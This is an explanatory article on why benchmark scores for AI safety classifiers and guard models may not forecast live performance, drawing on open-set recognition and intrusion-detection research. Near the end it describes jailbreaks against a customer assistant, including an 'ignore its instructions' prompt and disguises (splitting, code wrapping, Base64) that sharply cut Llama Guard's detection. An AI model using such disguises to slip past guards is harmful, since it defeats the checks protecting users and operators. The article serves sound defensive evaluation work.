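# Closed-world assumptions in the evaluation of safety and harmful-content classifiers

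## Safety classifiers, how they are tested, and what the tests assume

A safety classifier is an automated system that scores text, images or conversations for harm and flags whatever scores above a threshold. News sites and forums run them on readers' comments, and AI companies run them on the requests people send to a language model and on the model's replies. A guard model, such as Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma or Alibaba's Qwen Guard, is a safety classifier built from a language model to screen another model's inputs or outputs. Developers also use guard models to block jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

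Developers usually test a safety classifier on a fixed collection of harmful and harmless examples and count its mistakes. Readers tend to take the score as a forecast of how the classifier will do on live traffic. This relies on the closed-world assumption that the test includes every kind of input the classifier will receive. *UniGuard* (2026), which introduces a guard model, warns that good benchmark performance does not guarantee safety in open-ended use.

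### From a score to a decision

Perspective, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has offered free since 2017, is a simple example of how a safety classifier works. A website sends it a short text and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines toxicity as rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness likely to make people leave a discussion. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective received 500 million requests a day at its peak, and that publishers including the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems.

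The classifier computes a score s(x) for an input x and flags x when s(x) > t, where t is a threshold chosen by whoever runs the site. Lowering t catches more harm but raises more false alarms. A plugin for the forum software Discourse lets administrators set one threshold for asking writers whether they really want to post something potentially toxic, and another for flagging the post itself. At the default settings, Perspective's standard model flags an affectionate message containing a swear word, while its separate "severe toxicity" model lets the same message through.

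Hartmann and colleagues explain that Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic. Real comment sections do not have that balance, so a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance of harm.

A safety classifier guarding a language model usually decides whether to allow or block an exchange. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks, sorts these guards by whether they act on the prompt before it reaches the model, on the model's internal features during generation, or on the finished answer before the user sees it. Some guards examine single tokens (words or pieces of words), others a whole prompt or answer, and others the entire conversation. When a guard blocks an exchange, the user gets a stock refusal. An attack succeeds only if the guard allows the exchange and the model produces something harmful. If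 the guard misses an attack, the model may still refuse.

*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in partnership with the chip maker NVIDIA, gives reasons to check both prompts and outputs. Blocking a bad prompt early avoids running the main model. Checking the output catches harmful answers or images that come from innocent-looking requests. One guard model can score both the prompt and the output in a single call, but the firm's test scored only prompts and left the response field empty.

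### The metrics

Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 1,000 inputs, half of them harmful, with these invented results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Harmless | 50 | 450 | 500 |

The detection rate, which many papers call recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful inputs that the classifier flags, here 400/500, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, here 50/500, or 10%. Specificity is the share of harmless inputs that it does not flag, here 90%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are harmful, here 400/450, or about 89%.

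The detection rate uses only the top row of the table, and the false-positive rate uses only the bottom row. Precision uses a column, so it combines counts from both rows. If the developer had included fewer harmful inputs, precision would have fallen even though the classifier treated every input as before.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

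In counts, F1 is twice the number of correctly flagged inputs, divided by that doubled number plus all the errors, which here gives 800/(800 + 50 + 100), or 0.84. The formula leaves out the 450 harmless inputs that the classifier correctly let through. F1 also has no fixed baseline. A classifier that flags everything has a detection rate of 100% and a precision equal to the prevalence p, the share of all inputs that are harmful, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). That is 0.67 on a test where half the inputs are harmful and 0.13 on a test where 7% are. An F1 of 0.6 would therefore be poor on the first test and perhaps respectable on the second.

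AUROC is the probability that a random harmful input scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. AUROC does not depend on the share of inputs that are harmful, and it covers all thresholds if the tester has the scores themselves. If the tester has only a yes or no for each input, the result reflects a single threshold and doesn't show how the classifier would do at others. In the table above, a random harmful input scores higher than a random harmless one with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the two tie with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. Adding half the ties gives 0.85, which is the average of detection rate and specificity.

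Measures with the same name can also differ. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of AI safety benchmarks, lists several measures called F1 that differ in what counts as positive, how many classes there are, and whether they score a prompt or a single claim.

### How a benchmark is built

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, compared 14 openly available guard models on 79,331 samples. They divided the safety heading of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) risk framework into eight categories: violence, hate speech, suicide and self-harm, sexual content, harassment, profanity, threats, and health misinformation. They filled these categories with samples from four public datasets and discarded those that did not fit.

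| Source | Kept | Harmful | Harmless | Basis of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (requests for testing models' safeguards) | 103 of 400 | 103 | 0 | All harmful by design |
| StrongREJECT (forbidden prompts) | 154 of 313 | 154 | 0 | All harmful by design |
| BeaverTails (samples in 14 harm categories) | 11,553 of 27,186 | 11,553 | 0 | Human annotators |
| RealToxicityPrompts (openings of sentences from the web) | 67,521 of 99,442 | 31,583 | 35,938 | Perspective score above 0.5 |

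The authors removed cybercrime from the set because they class it as security rather than safety, and they also removed the BeaverTails material on terrorism and weapons. A buyer will therefore learn little from the result about how a guard model handles weapons or hacking.

RealToxicityPrompts makes up 85% of the set and supplies all of its harmless samples. Its labels come from Perspective, which scored each text's opening and continuation on seven attributes. The authors averaged the two scores for each attribute and called the text harmful if the highest average exceeded 0.5. They gave the guard model only the openings, so some labels may depend on a continuation it never received. Perspective's scores determined all of the harmless labels and 73% of the harmful ones, so the benchmark largely measures how well newer classifiers agree with an older one, at a cut-off the authors chose.

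Here are some of the results. The false-positive rates follow by arithmetic from the figures that Harsh and colleagues published.

| Model | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 84% | 46% | 69% | 0.76 |
| Nemotron Safety | 77% | 31% | 75% | 0.76 |
| WildGuard | 74% | 33% | 73% | 0.73 |
| Granite Guardian | 69% | 25% | 77% | 0.73 |
| ShieldGemma | 45% | 12% | 82% | 0.59 |
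| Llama Guard | 33% | 11% | 79% | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 25% | 7% | 81% | 0.38 |

The authors rank the models by detection rate because they consider missing harmful content worse than flagging harmless content. They conclude that Qwen Guard is best and that models such as GPT-OSS Safeguard are dangerously conservative. However, a program that flagged every input would rank first, and its F1 of 0.71 on this set would be higher than that of eight of the 14 models.

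Much of the gap between the models comes from their different thresholds for calling an input unsafe. Qwen Guard sorts inputs into safe, unsafe and controversial, and the authors counted controversial as unsafe. If they had counted it as safe, Qwen Guard's detection rate would have dropped from 84% to 47%, its rank from first to tenth, and its false-positive rate from 46% to about 7%, the same as GPT-OSS Safeguard's. At that false-positive rate, Qwen Guard still detects more of the harmful samples than GPT-OSS Safeguard, but its lead is 47% to 25% rather than 84% to 25%.

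The overall detection rate also averages results that vary widely by dataset and type of harm. The five models with the highest detection rates each caught at least 99% of HarmBench but 62% to 80% of RealToxicityPrompts. Across all 14 models, average detection ranged from 43% for threats to 78% for suicide and self-harm, a category with only 173 samples.

Artificial Analysis used 7,232 prompts from three datasets. ToxicChat, the largest, consists of real prompts from a public chatbot demo, about 7% of them toxic. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words and 200 harmful prompts. WildGuardTest mixes synthetic and human-written examples. Artificial Analysis weighted the three F1 scores equally so that the largest dataset would not dominate the result. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) merges nine datasets into 32,460 samples, relabels them under a single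 list of 15 categories, and balances safe and unsafe samples. In most of these datasets, the designers chose the share of harmful examples, which is unrelated to how often harm occurs in use.

### From Reiter's logic to classifier tests

The term "closed-world assumption" comes from database logic. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, asked how a program should answer a question when the database has no entry that settles it. Under the closed-world assumption, the program takes a positive fact to be false if no proof of it exists. In Reiter's example, if nothing in an airline's database shows that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, one concludes that it does not. Under the open-world assumption, a missing entry leaves the question open.

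Reiter wanted to avoid listing negative facts, such as every pair of cities that no flight connects, because they vastly outnumber positive ones. He also made clear that the rule presumes total knowledge of the domain. An airline has that knowledge about its own flights because it decides what they are, but no developer has it about users' future requests.

A safety classifier's instructions can contain a version of Reiter's rule. OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard takes a written policy from whoever runs it. The policy that Artificial Analysis wrote for its test lists nine kinds of violation and assigns "anything else" to the safe label, which is the rule almost word for word. NVIDIA's template for one of its guard models is a little more open because its 23 categories include "Other" and "Needs Caution". A closed list can also lead a model to flag a prompt under the wrong category. *ProGuard* (2025)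 found that general-purpose models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash tend to assign unsafe prompts of an unlisted kind to one of the listed categories.

In testing, the closed-world assumption is about which examples a classifier will encounter. Computer security researchers have used the term this way for years. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) criticize the fact that many researchers evaluate detection methods only in a closed-world setting with little variety and no change over time. One of their cases is website fingerprinting, in which an eavesdropper guesses from encrypted traffic which site somebody is visiting. The guess is much easier if the experimenter assumes that people visit only sites on a fixed list.

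A safety classifier's detection rate in use is the sum of w × d over all kinds of harmful input, where w is the share of harmful traffic that belongs to a given kind and d is the detection rate on that kind. A test score is the same sum calculated with the shares in the test set, where any kind the designers left out has a share of zero. Treating the score as a forecast therefore assumes that the missing kinds never occur in use, or that the classifier detects them as well as it detects the rest.

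A test can omit some kinds of harmful input, such as requests in slang that postdates the test, and these cause misses. It can also omit some kinds of harmless input, such as a nurse's question about lethal doses, which cause false alarms. These false alarms may occur where a classifier labels inputs positive even though they are far from any training example. In the theory of open-set recognition, this hazard is measured as open space risk.

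When a classifier's tested false-positive rate is low, untested kinds of input can change it by a much larger factor than they change the detection rate. Suppose the tested detection rate is 80%, and a tenth of the harmful traffic is of kinds the test left out. If the 80% holds for everything else, the true rate lies between 72% (the classifier misses all the new material) and 82% (it catches all of it). Suppose also that the tested false-positive rate is 1%, and 5% of the harmless traffic is of untested kinds. If the tested rate again holds for the rest, the true rate lies between 0.95% and 5.95%, so a small share of unfamiliar harmless input can increase false alarms almost sixfold.

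The 14-model comparison is closed on the harmless side because all its harmless samples are sentences from the web. All its samples from HarmBench, StrongREJECT and BeaverTails are harmful, and it has no harmless samples from any dataset made for testing AI assistants. A guard model could therefore flag every request for an assistant's help without lowering its score. Harsh and colleagues list the single source of harmless samples as a limitation. They also checked that the rankings look similar within RealToxicityPrompts and outside it, but that check only compares models and cannot supply a false-positive rate for a chatbot's ordinary users.

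### The five premises

To get from a test score to performance in use, one needs five premises:

1. The harm categories are the right ones: what the benchmark counts as harmful is what the operator wants to catch.
2. The harmful inputs in the test resemble the harmful inputs in use, so the detection rate carries over.
3. The harmless inputs in the test resemble the harmless inputs in use, so the threshold keeps its false-positive rate.
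4. The harmful share of inputs is similar in the test and in use, or the metric does not depend on it.
5. Inputs do not change in response to the classifier.

Qwen Guard's 84% detection rate in the comparison may not hold for a particular chatbot. The comparison's categories don't fit an operator who is worried about weapons. Even for other operators, the detection rate depends on which harmful requests arrive, since Qwen Guard caught 95% of the BeaverTails samples and 55% of the StrongREJECT ones. The false-positive rate of 46% may greatly overstate the rate on a chatbot, because many of the harmless samples are web sentences that came close to Perspective's cut-off, unlike most questions to a chatbot. A mismatch between test and use can therefore make a classifier look better or worse than it will be in use. Some of the people it blocks will also rephrase and try again, which becomes an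 adaptive attack if they are determined.

Unlike the other four premises, the premise about the harmful share concerns proportions rather than missing classes, so it can fail even when the test includes every kind of input. If the classifier from the invented table receives the same kinds of input, but only 10 in 1,000 are harmful instead of 500, it flags 8 of the 10 harmful inputs and 99 of the 990 harmless ones. Its detection rate, false-positive rate and AUROC stay the same, but its precision falls from 89% to 7.5%, as Bayes' theorem predicts. Conversely, a test with a realistic harmful share can still lack whole kinds of harm. Reporting the detection rate and the false-positive rate separately solves the problem of proportions but doesn't address the other four premises.

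Benchmark results often mix the effect of the proportion of harmful inputs with the effect of which inputs count as harmless. Harsh and colleagues raised the Perspective cut-off for calling a text harmful from 0.3 to 0.7, which reduced the harmful share of their set from 91% to 24%. Qwen Guard's precision fell from 97% to 34%, although the model had not changed and, by their figures, flagged the same 53,000 or so inputs throughout. The drop came partly from the change in proportions and partly from a change in the harmless group. Raising the cut-off moved borderline texts that Qwen Guard flags into that group, which increased its false-positive rate from about 25% to 58%.

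These premises often fail in neighbouring fields. Arp and colleagues checked 30 papers from leading security conferences, on subjects such as malware and network intrusion, for ten pitfalls. Sampling bias, meaning data that do not represent the real problem, was at least partly present in 90% of the papers. More than half relied on laboratory evaluation alone, and more than half inadequately described what an attacker might do. Only 10% neglected the base rate. The same pitfalls apply to guard models, but the percentages do not, because none of the 30 papers is about guard models.

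They also measured the effect of one such failure. They trained a malware detector called DREBIN on 10,000 harmless Android apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese app stores, and it caught 96% of the malware. When the malicious apps also came from Google Play, it caught 85%. Accuracy, the share of all apps it classified correctly, fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address play.google.com, so the detector had partly learned to tell app stores apart. Many guard-model datasets also take their harmful examples from one source and their harmless examples from another.

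Label noise and overfitting are more familiar problems, separate from all five premises. Label noise means that some benchmark labels are wrong. *CourtGuard* (2026) used a model to find texts that seemed to break a written safety policy but were labeled harmless, and changed a label only when all three human auditors agreed that the text broke the policy. It reports flip rates of 14.67% for BeaverTails and 14.44% for ToxicChat. The audit focused on harmful texts labeled harmless, so it provides little information about how many harmless texts are labeled harmful.

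Machine-generated labels can also change when the model is retrained. Hartmann and colleagues describe how other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version of Perspective. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number labelled toxic. Jigsaw had retrained the model without a changelog. Nobody will be able to repeat this comparison after December 31, 2026, when the service is due to end according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

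A classifier overfits when it learns its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. A test normally exposes this, unless test examples have leaked into the training data. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) added 20% of the test data to a language model's fine-tuning data. F1 rose by roughly 0.08 to 0.11, and the gains grew nearly in proportion as they leaked more.

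If Harsh and colleagues drew another 79,331 samples from the same four sources, kept them out of every training set and had each label checked by hand, they would eliminate the leakage and the label noise, but the harmless samples would still all be sentences from the web.

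## Open-set recognition: classifying when some classes are unknown

Developers train a classifier on a fixed list of classes, and users then send it inputs that belong to none of them. Open-set recognition is the study of classifiers that can detect such inputs. The field grew out of computer vision, where Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues first formally defined the problem in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013). They pointed out that researchers almost always tested image classifiers only on classes that appeared in training. A biologist who wants software to find one species of fish has a harder problem, because the camera will record countless other things and nobody can collect training pictures of them all.

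### Why a linear classifier labels half of all space positive

Scheirer and colleagues began with the support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier of the time. An SVM takes each image as a list of d numbers, which makes the image a point in d-dimensional space. In its linear form it computes a score

f(x) = w · x + b

and labels x positive when the score is above zero. "Positive" here means the class of interest, such as dogs. Training picks the w and b that leave the widest possible gap, or margin, between the positive and negative examples.

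The boundary f(x) = 0 is a flat plane, so everything on one side of it is positive, however far it lies from any example. Moving away from the boundary only raises the score. For any starting point x₀ and any positive number t,

f(x₀ + tw) = f(x₀) + t‖w‖²

which grows without limit as t grows. Scheirer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier that has learned to separate dogs from frogs and birds. A raccoon lands on the dog side of the plane, far from every dog in the training set, and the SVM calls it a dog. A wide margin doesn't help, because it only concerns the space between the known classes, and most of space is somewhere else.

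Guard models are neural networks, but their last step often computes a linear score too, from the network's internal features. The same geometry then holds for those features, though real prompts may reach only a small part of the feature space.

### Openness and open space risk

Scheirer and colleagues measure how open a problem is from three counts: the target classes the system must identify, the classes in training, and the classes in testing.

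openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes))

Consider a face recognition system trained to identify 12 people. If the test includes only those 12, the fraction under the root is 24/24 and openness is zero. If the test includes 24 people, the fraction is 24/36, its square root is 0.816, and openness is about 18%. With 200 people, the fraction is 24/212, its square root is 0.336, and openness is about 66%. The square root makes the measure rise gradually; without it, the last figure would be 89%.

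Openness is a property of the test. To describe the classifier, Scheirer and colleagues introduced open space risk. Let f(x) be 1 where the classifier labels x positive and 0 elsewhere. Let S be a large ball that contains all the positive training examples, and let O be the part of it that is far from known data. Then

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

which is the share of the positively labeled volume that lies in open space. They count volume because of the principle of indifference: where there is no data, there is no reason to think one label likelier than another, so every unit of positively labeled open space carries the same risk. They present the formula as one possible definition among several.

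Suppose the training data lie in a ball of radius r, inside a larger ball of radius R with the same centre, and everything between the two counts as open space. For a half-space bounded by a plane through the centre, the open space risk in d dimensions is 1 − (r/R)^d, because the plane cuts both balls in half. If R is twice r, the risk is 75% in two dimensions and 99.9% in ten. One of the image descriptions in their experiments has 3,780 dimensions, where an outer ball only 1% wider than the inner one puts the risk within a trillionth of 1.

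A classifier could shrink its open space risk by labeling almost nothing positive. The formal problem therefore adds the empirical risk R_E, which is the error on the training data:

minimize R_O(f) + λR_E(f)

The constant λ sets how heavily training errors count. The training data include positive examples and examples of some negative classes, while other negative classes appear only in the test. Scheirer and colleagues require the test to have openness above zero. By that standard, a benchmark whose test examples all come from the training classes cannot evaluate an open-set classifier.

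### The 1-vs-set machine

Their own solution, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second plane so that the positive region becomes a slab instead of a half-space. It works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary linear SVM and compute its score for every training example.
2. Keep the SVM's boundary as the near plane, and put a parallel far plane at the highest score of any positive example.
3. Move each plane from one training example's score to the next, looking for the lowest total of slab risk and training error.
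4. Nudge each plane into the gap between neighbouring examples, or beyond the last one, by an amount that the user sets.
5. Label a new input positive only if its score falls between the two planes.

The main part of the slab risk is g/s + s/g, where g is the gap between the planes and s is the smallest gap that would hold all the positive examples. The first term grows when the slab is too wide and accepts raccoons, and the second grows when it is too narrow and rejects unusual dogs. The user can also add penalties for the space next to each plane. Without those penalties, the risk from these two terms is smallest when g equals s.

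The slab is still unbounded in every direction parallel to the planes. Scheirer and colleagues treat its open space risk as zero because a slab fills a vanishing fraction of a ball as the ball grows. But their definition divides by the positively labeled volume rather than the volume of the whole ball. Under that definition, the slab's risk also approaches 1, because almost all of the slab is far from the data. The second plane does greatly reduce how much open space the classifier labels positive, which seems to be what matters in the experiments.

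For these experiments, the researchers took training images from Caltech 256 and negative test images from ImageNet. In one set-up with 88 classes, they trained each classifier on 70 positive images and on 14 images from each of five other classes. They then tested it on 30 positive images and 435 negative ones, with most of the negatives from classes absent from its training data. They repeated this five times with each class as the positive one. The 1-vs-set machine had a significantly higher F1 than the comparable linear SVMs in all but one comparison. At the highest openness tested, 82%, it made 8,129 fewer false positives than a linear SVM trained on the same images.

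In the face experiment, the SVM and the 1-vs-set machine scored about equally high when the test contained only the 12 people used in training. When the researchers added up to 82 people who were not in the training set, a large gap opened between the two classifiers' scores. The closed test alone would have given no reason to prefer either one.

According to the research group's project page, UCCS's *Open Vision (NSF IIS-1320956)*, the group's next classifiers used a "compact abating probability", a probability of class membership that decreases with distance from the training data. A threshold on that probability properly bounds the positive region, keeping it near known examples.

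### OpenMax, and why confidence is a poor guide

Deep networks usually end in a softmax, a formula that turns the scores v₁, …, v_N for the N known classes into probabilities:

P(j) = e^(v_j) / (e^(v₁) + … + e^(v_N))

The probabilities a classifier gives to the known classes always add up to 1, so an input from an unknown class still gets a most likely known class. Rejecting inputs whose highest probability falls below a threshold often fails to catch such an input, as Bendale and Boult showed in 2016 in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*. They used "fooling images", patterns that other researchers had generated to make a network report a given class, although people don't recognize that class in them. A network gave the fooling image for "baseball" a probability of 1.0, higher than the 0.94 it gave a real photograph of a baseball. For "hammerhead shark", the figures were 0.98 and 0.57.

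Bendale and Boult replaced the softmax with a layer called OpenMax, which compares the whole pattern of class scores with the usual pattern for the class. A picture of a hammerhead normally also raises the scores for other sharks and for whales, but a fooling image usually doesn't. Before testing, OpenMax averages the score patterns of the correctly classified training images in each class, measures how far each image lies from its class average, and fits a Weibull distribution to the 20 largest distances. At test time, it uses this distribution to estimate the probability that a new image is too far from the average to belong to the class. It lowers the scores of the highest-scoring classes accordingly and adds the amount removed to an extra class, "unknown". It then applies the softmax to all the classes, including "unknown", and rejects the image if "unknown" wins or if the winning probability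 is low.

In an invented example, a network with three classes gives an image the scores 10, 4 and 2. Softmax gives the first class a probability of 99.7%. But this pattern of scores is far from that class's average, so OpenMax moves 80% of the leading score to an "unknown" class. The scores become 2, 4 and 2, with 8 for "unknown", and the probability of "unknown" is about 98%.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an image classifier, with 50,000 images from its 1,000 classes, 15,000 from 360 other classes, and 15,000 fooling images. OpenMax handled 9,847 more images correctly than the plain network and 3,450 more than a softmax with the best threshold, so the threshold alone accounts for 6,397 of the 9,847, or about two thirds of the gain. OpenMax reached an F1 of 0.595, against 0.407 for a 1-vs-set machine using the same network's scores. They also proved that OpenMax limits open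 space risk when distance is measured between score patterns. An input that a person would consider new can still be close to a known class by that measure. For example, they expected OpenMax to have trouble with an unlisted species of shark, because its score pattern resembles those of the listed species.

In *Learning and the Unknown*, Boult, Cruz and colleagues (2019) argue that two older ways of handling unknown inputs are not enough. One is the reject option, where the classifier declines to decide about uncertain inputs. But an unknown input need not look uncertain, and inputs from known classes can be uncertain too, such as a blurry picture halfway between a dog and a wolf. The other is a background class, which developers fill with examples of things they are not interested in. It only covers the kinds of examples that somebody thought to collect. Boult and colleagues also consider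 the purpose-built open-set methods of the time insufficient, especially for deep networks.

Guard models use both remedies. Qwen Guard's "controversial" label is close to a reject option, and the harmless half of any guard model's training set is a background class. The AlexNet results suggest that a middle label is worth having, since a plain threshold achieved much of what OpenMax did. But a middle label would not help with a new jailbreak that the guard scores as safe with high confidence.

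### Whether a better ordinary classifier is enough

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, questioned whether open-set recognition needs special methods. They trained image classifiers on some of the classes in a dataset and held out the rest as unknowns, for instance training on six of the ten digits and holding out the other four. They then compared accuracy on the known classes with the AUROC for telling known from unknown. Across the standard datasets and three training methods, the correlation was 0.95, so classifiers that were more accurate on known classes were generally also better at detecting unknown ones.

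The pattern also held at larger scale, though less tightly. Vaze and colleagues tested a range of networks trained on 1,000 ImageNet classes on two further sets of 1,000 classes. The hard set was close in meaning to the known classes, and the easy set was more distant. The correlations were 0.88 on the hard set and 0.63 on the easy one, or 0.99 and 1.00 within a single family of networks, ResNet. The researchers then improved a plain classifier with longer training and other standard techniques, and used its highest raw score to measure how familiar an image was. This classifier beat the best published results on four of six benchmarks.

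Their explanation relies on calibration. A classifier is calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence, and likewise at other confidence levels. Common training methods would produce a perfectly calibrated classifier given infinite data, so they argue that more accurate classifiers should be closer to calibrated. They conclude that these classifiers should also be less confident about inputs outside the known classes. This last step is weak because calibration describes only predictions about the known classes and doesn't constrain confidence on other inputs. That confidence was badly wrong on Bendale and Boult's fooling images, for example.

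The correlation between performance on known and unknown classes has exceptions. One vision transformer departed from the trend, but it had seen the "unknown" categories in an earlier phase of training. The same problem is worse for guard models, because the language models inside them were trained on so much text that it is hard to name a topic that was missing from their training. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (2024), which tested models that learn from images and text together, found that the correlation seemed to hold for classifiers but not for object detectors, which also locate things in a picture. The detector with the best score on known classes had the worst on unknown ones. A longer list of classes did not solve the problem, because adding classes made the classifiers worse on both known and unknown ones.

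If the correlation carried over to safety classifiers, a benchmark would still help researchers choose between guard models, even when its detection rate is a bad forecast. But a correlation across models does not show how many unfamiliar inputs the best model will miss. Researchers can measure that directly by leaving a whole dataset out of training.

Vaze and colleagues also found that openness is a flawed measure of difficulty. Their easy and hard sets each have 1,000 unknown classes, so both tests have an openness of 18% by Scheirer's formula. Yet the choice of unknown classes changed performance far more than their number did.

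### When detection cannot be learned

The experiments do not show whether any method could come with a guarantee. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which extends a 2022 conference paper, addresses this question. Out-of-distribution detection, a close relative of open-set recognition, requires a system to spot inputs that do not come from the source of its training data. In the paper's set-up, a fraction π of the test inputs comes from an unknown source and the rest from the known one. The training data come only from the known source, and the learner is not given π. Detection counts as learnable if, with enough training data, some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best achievable error, at a rate that holds for every case under consideration.

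Their first result is that this is impossible if known and unknown inputs overlap in some of the cases. In a simple invented example, the known inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. In world A, 10% of test inputs are unknown and lie between 2 and 3, so a detector that calls everything from 0 to 1 known and the rest unknown makes no errors. In world B, 90% of test inputs are unknown and also lie between 0 and 1, so the best policy is to call everything unknown, which has an error of 10%. The training data are identical in the two worlds, so more data of the same sort would not help a learner choose between these policies. A learner that calls the numbers from 0 to 1 known has an error of 90% in world B, and one that calls them unknown has an error of 90% in world A.

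Prompts can overlap in this way. A nurse may ask how much of a drug is fatal, and a new kind of misuser may later ask the same question in the same words.

Fang and colleagues then assume that known and unknown inputs never overlap. Even so, detection is not learnable under some conditions, which depend on the family of classifiers. For standard fully connected neural networks, it is learnable if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Intuitively, if the set is finite, a large enough sample will include nearly everything the known source produces, and the learner can label the rest unknown. Prompts of limited length form a finite set, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens, so a guarantee that depends on seeing most of the likely ones may have no practical use.

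They prove matching results for AUROC, so the difficulty is not due only to the unknown fraction π. Their positive results cover narrower cases, such as a finite number of known sources that satisfy a compatibility condition. For images, they conclude that detection is learnable when unknown images clearly differ from known ones in both subject and style. They advise against expecting any one algorithm to work everywhere.

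Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider such results too pessimistic, given that detectors work reasonably well in practice. They attribute this partly to the requirement that a single sample size be large enough in every case. If the required sample size can vary by case, several of the negative results become positive, and they provide algorithms for them. A developer would still need to know which case applies to a given product to say how much data is enough.

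### From images to prompts

Classes are harder to define for prompts than for photographs. Image datasets come with nouns as labels, but prompts can be sorted by topic, harm category, language, jailbreak technique or the writer's purpose, and openness depends on the choice. For example, suppose a guard model has eight harm categories and one harmless class, and a test adds three new kinds of harm. With nine target classes, nine training classes and 12 test classes, openness is about 7%. Splitting each of the three new kinds into ten subtypes gives the test 39 classes and raises openness to about 39%, even though the prompts are the same.

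Open space risk requires only a measure of distance, not a list of classes. But Scheirer's definition treats every unknown class as negative, so a classifier should withhold the positive label from unfamiliar inputs. This is reasonable when the task is to recognize dogs, but a safety classifier that did this would let through every unfamiliar kind of harm. The opposite policy, drawing a tight boundary around familiar harmless inputs and flagging everything outside it, catches new harms but also blocks every harmless user whose input is unfamiliar. The theory can help find unfamiliar inputs, but it cannot separate the harmful ones from the harmless ones. If 1,000 prompts a day are unlike anything in training and 20 of them are harmful, the first policy misses all 20 and the second raises 980 false alarms.

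Researchers in computer security had already met this difficulty. In 2010 Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson published *Outside the Closed World*, about programs that watch network traffic for break-ins. Some of these programs look for signatures of known attacks. Others, called anomaly detectors, learn what normal traffic looks like and report departures from it, which in principle should reveal new kinds of attack. Academics had written many papers about machine learning for anomaly detection, but Sommer and Paxson found that hardly anyone used it in real networks. They asked why, given how well machine learning had worked for spam filtering and product recommendations.

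Sommer and Paxson's main argument is that machine learning is better at finding things similar to what it has seen than at finding meaningful outliers. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail. An anomaly detector learns only from examples of normal traffic, so its designers have to assume that those examples cover everything normal. Sommer and Paxson call this a closed-world assumption and doubt that it holds in practice. They conclude that machine learning is better suited to detecting variants of known attacks than to discovering new ones, although anomaly detection is usually promoted as a way to discover new attacks.

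They add several reasons why intrusion detection is especially hard. Normal traffic varies so much that something unusual is always happening. Errors do more harm than a bad book recommendation does to a shop, because each false alarm takes up an analyst's time. Attacks are also rare, so false alarms easily outnumber real ones, as Stefan Axelsson had calculated a decade earlier. Good test data are scarce because network owners rarely share their traffic. Finally, the detector reports only that something is abnormal, while the operator needs to know whether it is an attack, a problem they call the semantic gap.

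Much of this carries over to AI assistants. People's requests vary at least as much as network traffic, and a prompt in an unusual dialect is abnormal without being an attack. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because developers of guard models have large collections of both harmful and harmless prompts, which makes their task closer to spam filtering. If Sommer and Paxson's argument holds, guard models should do well on new wordings of old jailbreaks and poorly on new kinds of jailbreak.

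### AdaptiveGuard

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) built a guard model on the premise that a new jailbreak is an out-of-distribution input. Their industrial partner was Transurban, a toll road company that had replaced a menu-driven customer assistant with one based on a language model. The old assistant could give only fixed answers, but the new one might respond if a customer told it to ignore its instructions and explain how to avoid a toll.

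In a first test of an existing guard, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard flagged 72 of 100 harmful prompts in plain English. When the same prompts were disguised, it flagged 50% of those split by a template into pieces for the model to reassemble, 20% of those surrounded by computer code, and 12% of those in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits.

AdaptiveGuard uses GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Yang and colleagues trained it to separate 6,905 safe from 12,233 unsafe prompts in a dataset called Aegis, all under 100 characters. At the same time they showed it 17,176 jailbreak prompts from another collection and trained it to treat them as out-of-distribution. To judge a new prompt, the system takes a vector f(x) from the network's second-to-last layer and computes its distance from the average safe prompt and from the average unsafe one:

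d_c(x) = √((f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c))

Here μ_c is the average for class c, and Σ describes how the training prompts spread around their class averages. This is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to differences in directions where the training data vary little. If the smaller of the two distances exceeds a threshold, the system treats the prompt as out-of-distribution and updates the model on it. Each update changes only a small set of added parameters, to keep the model from forgetting what it learned earlier.

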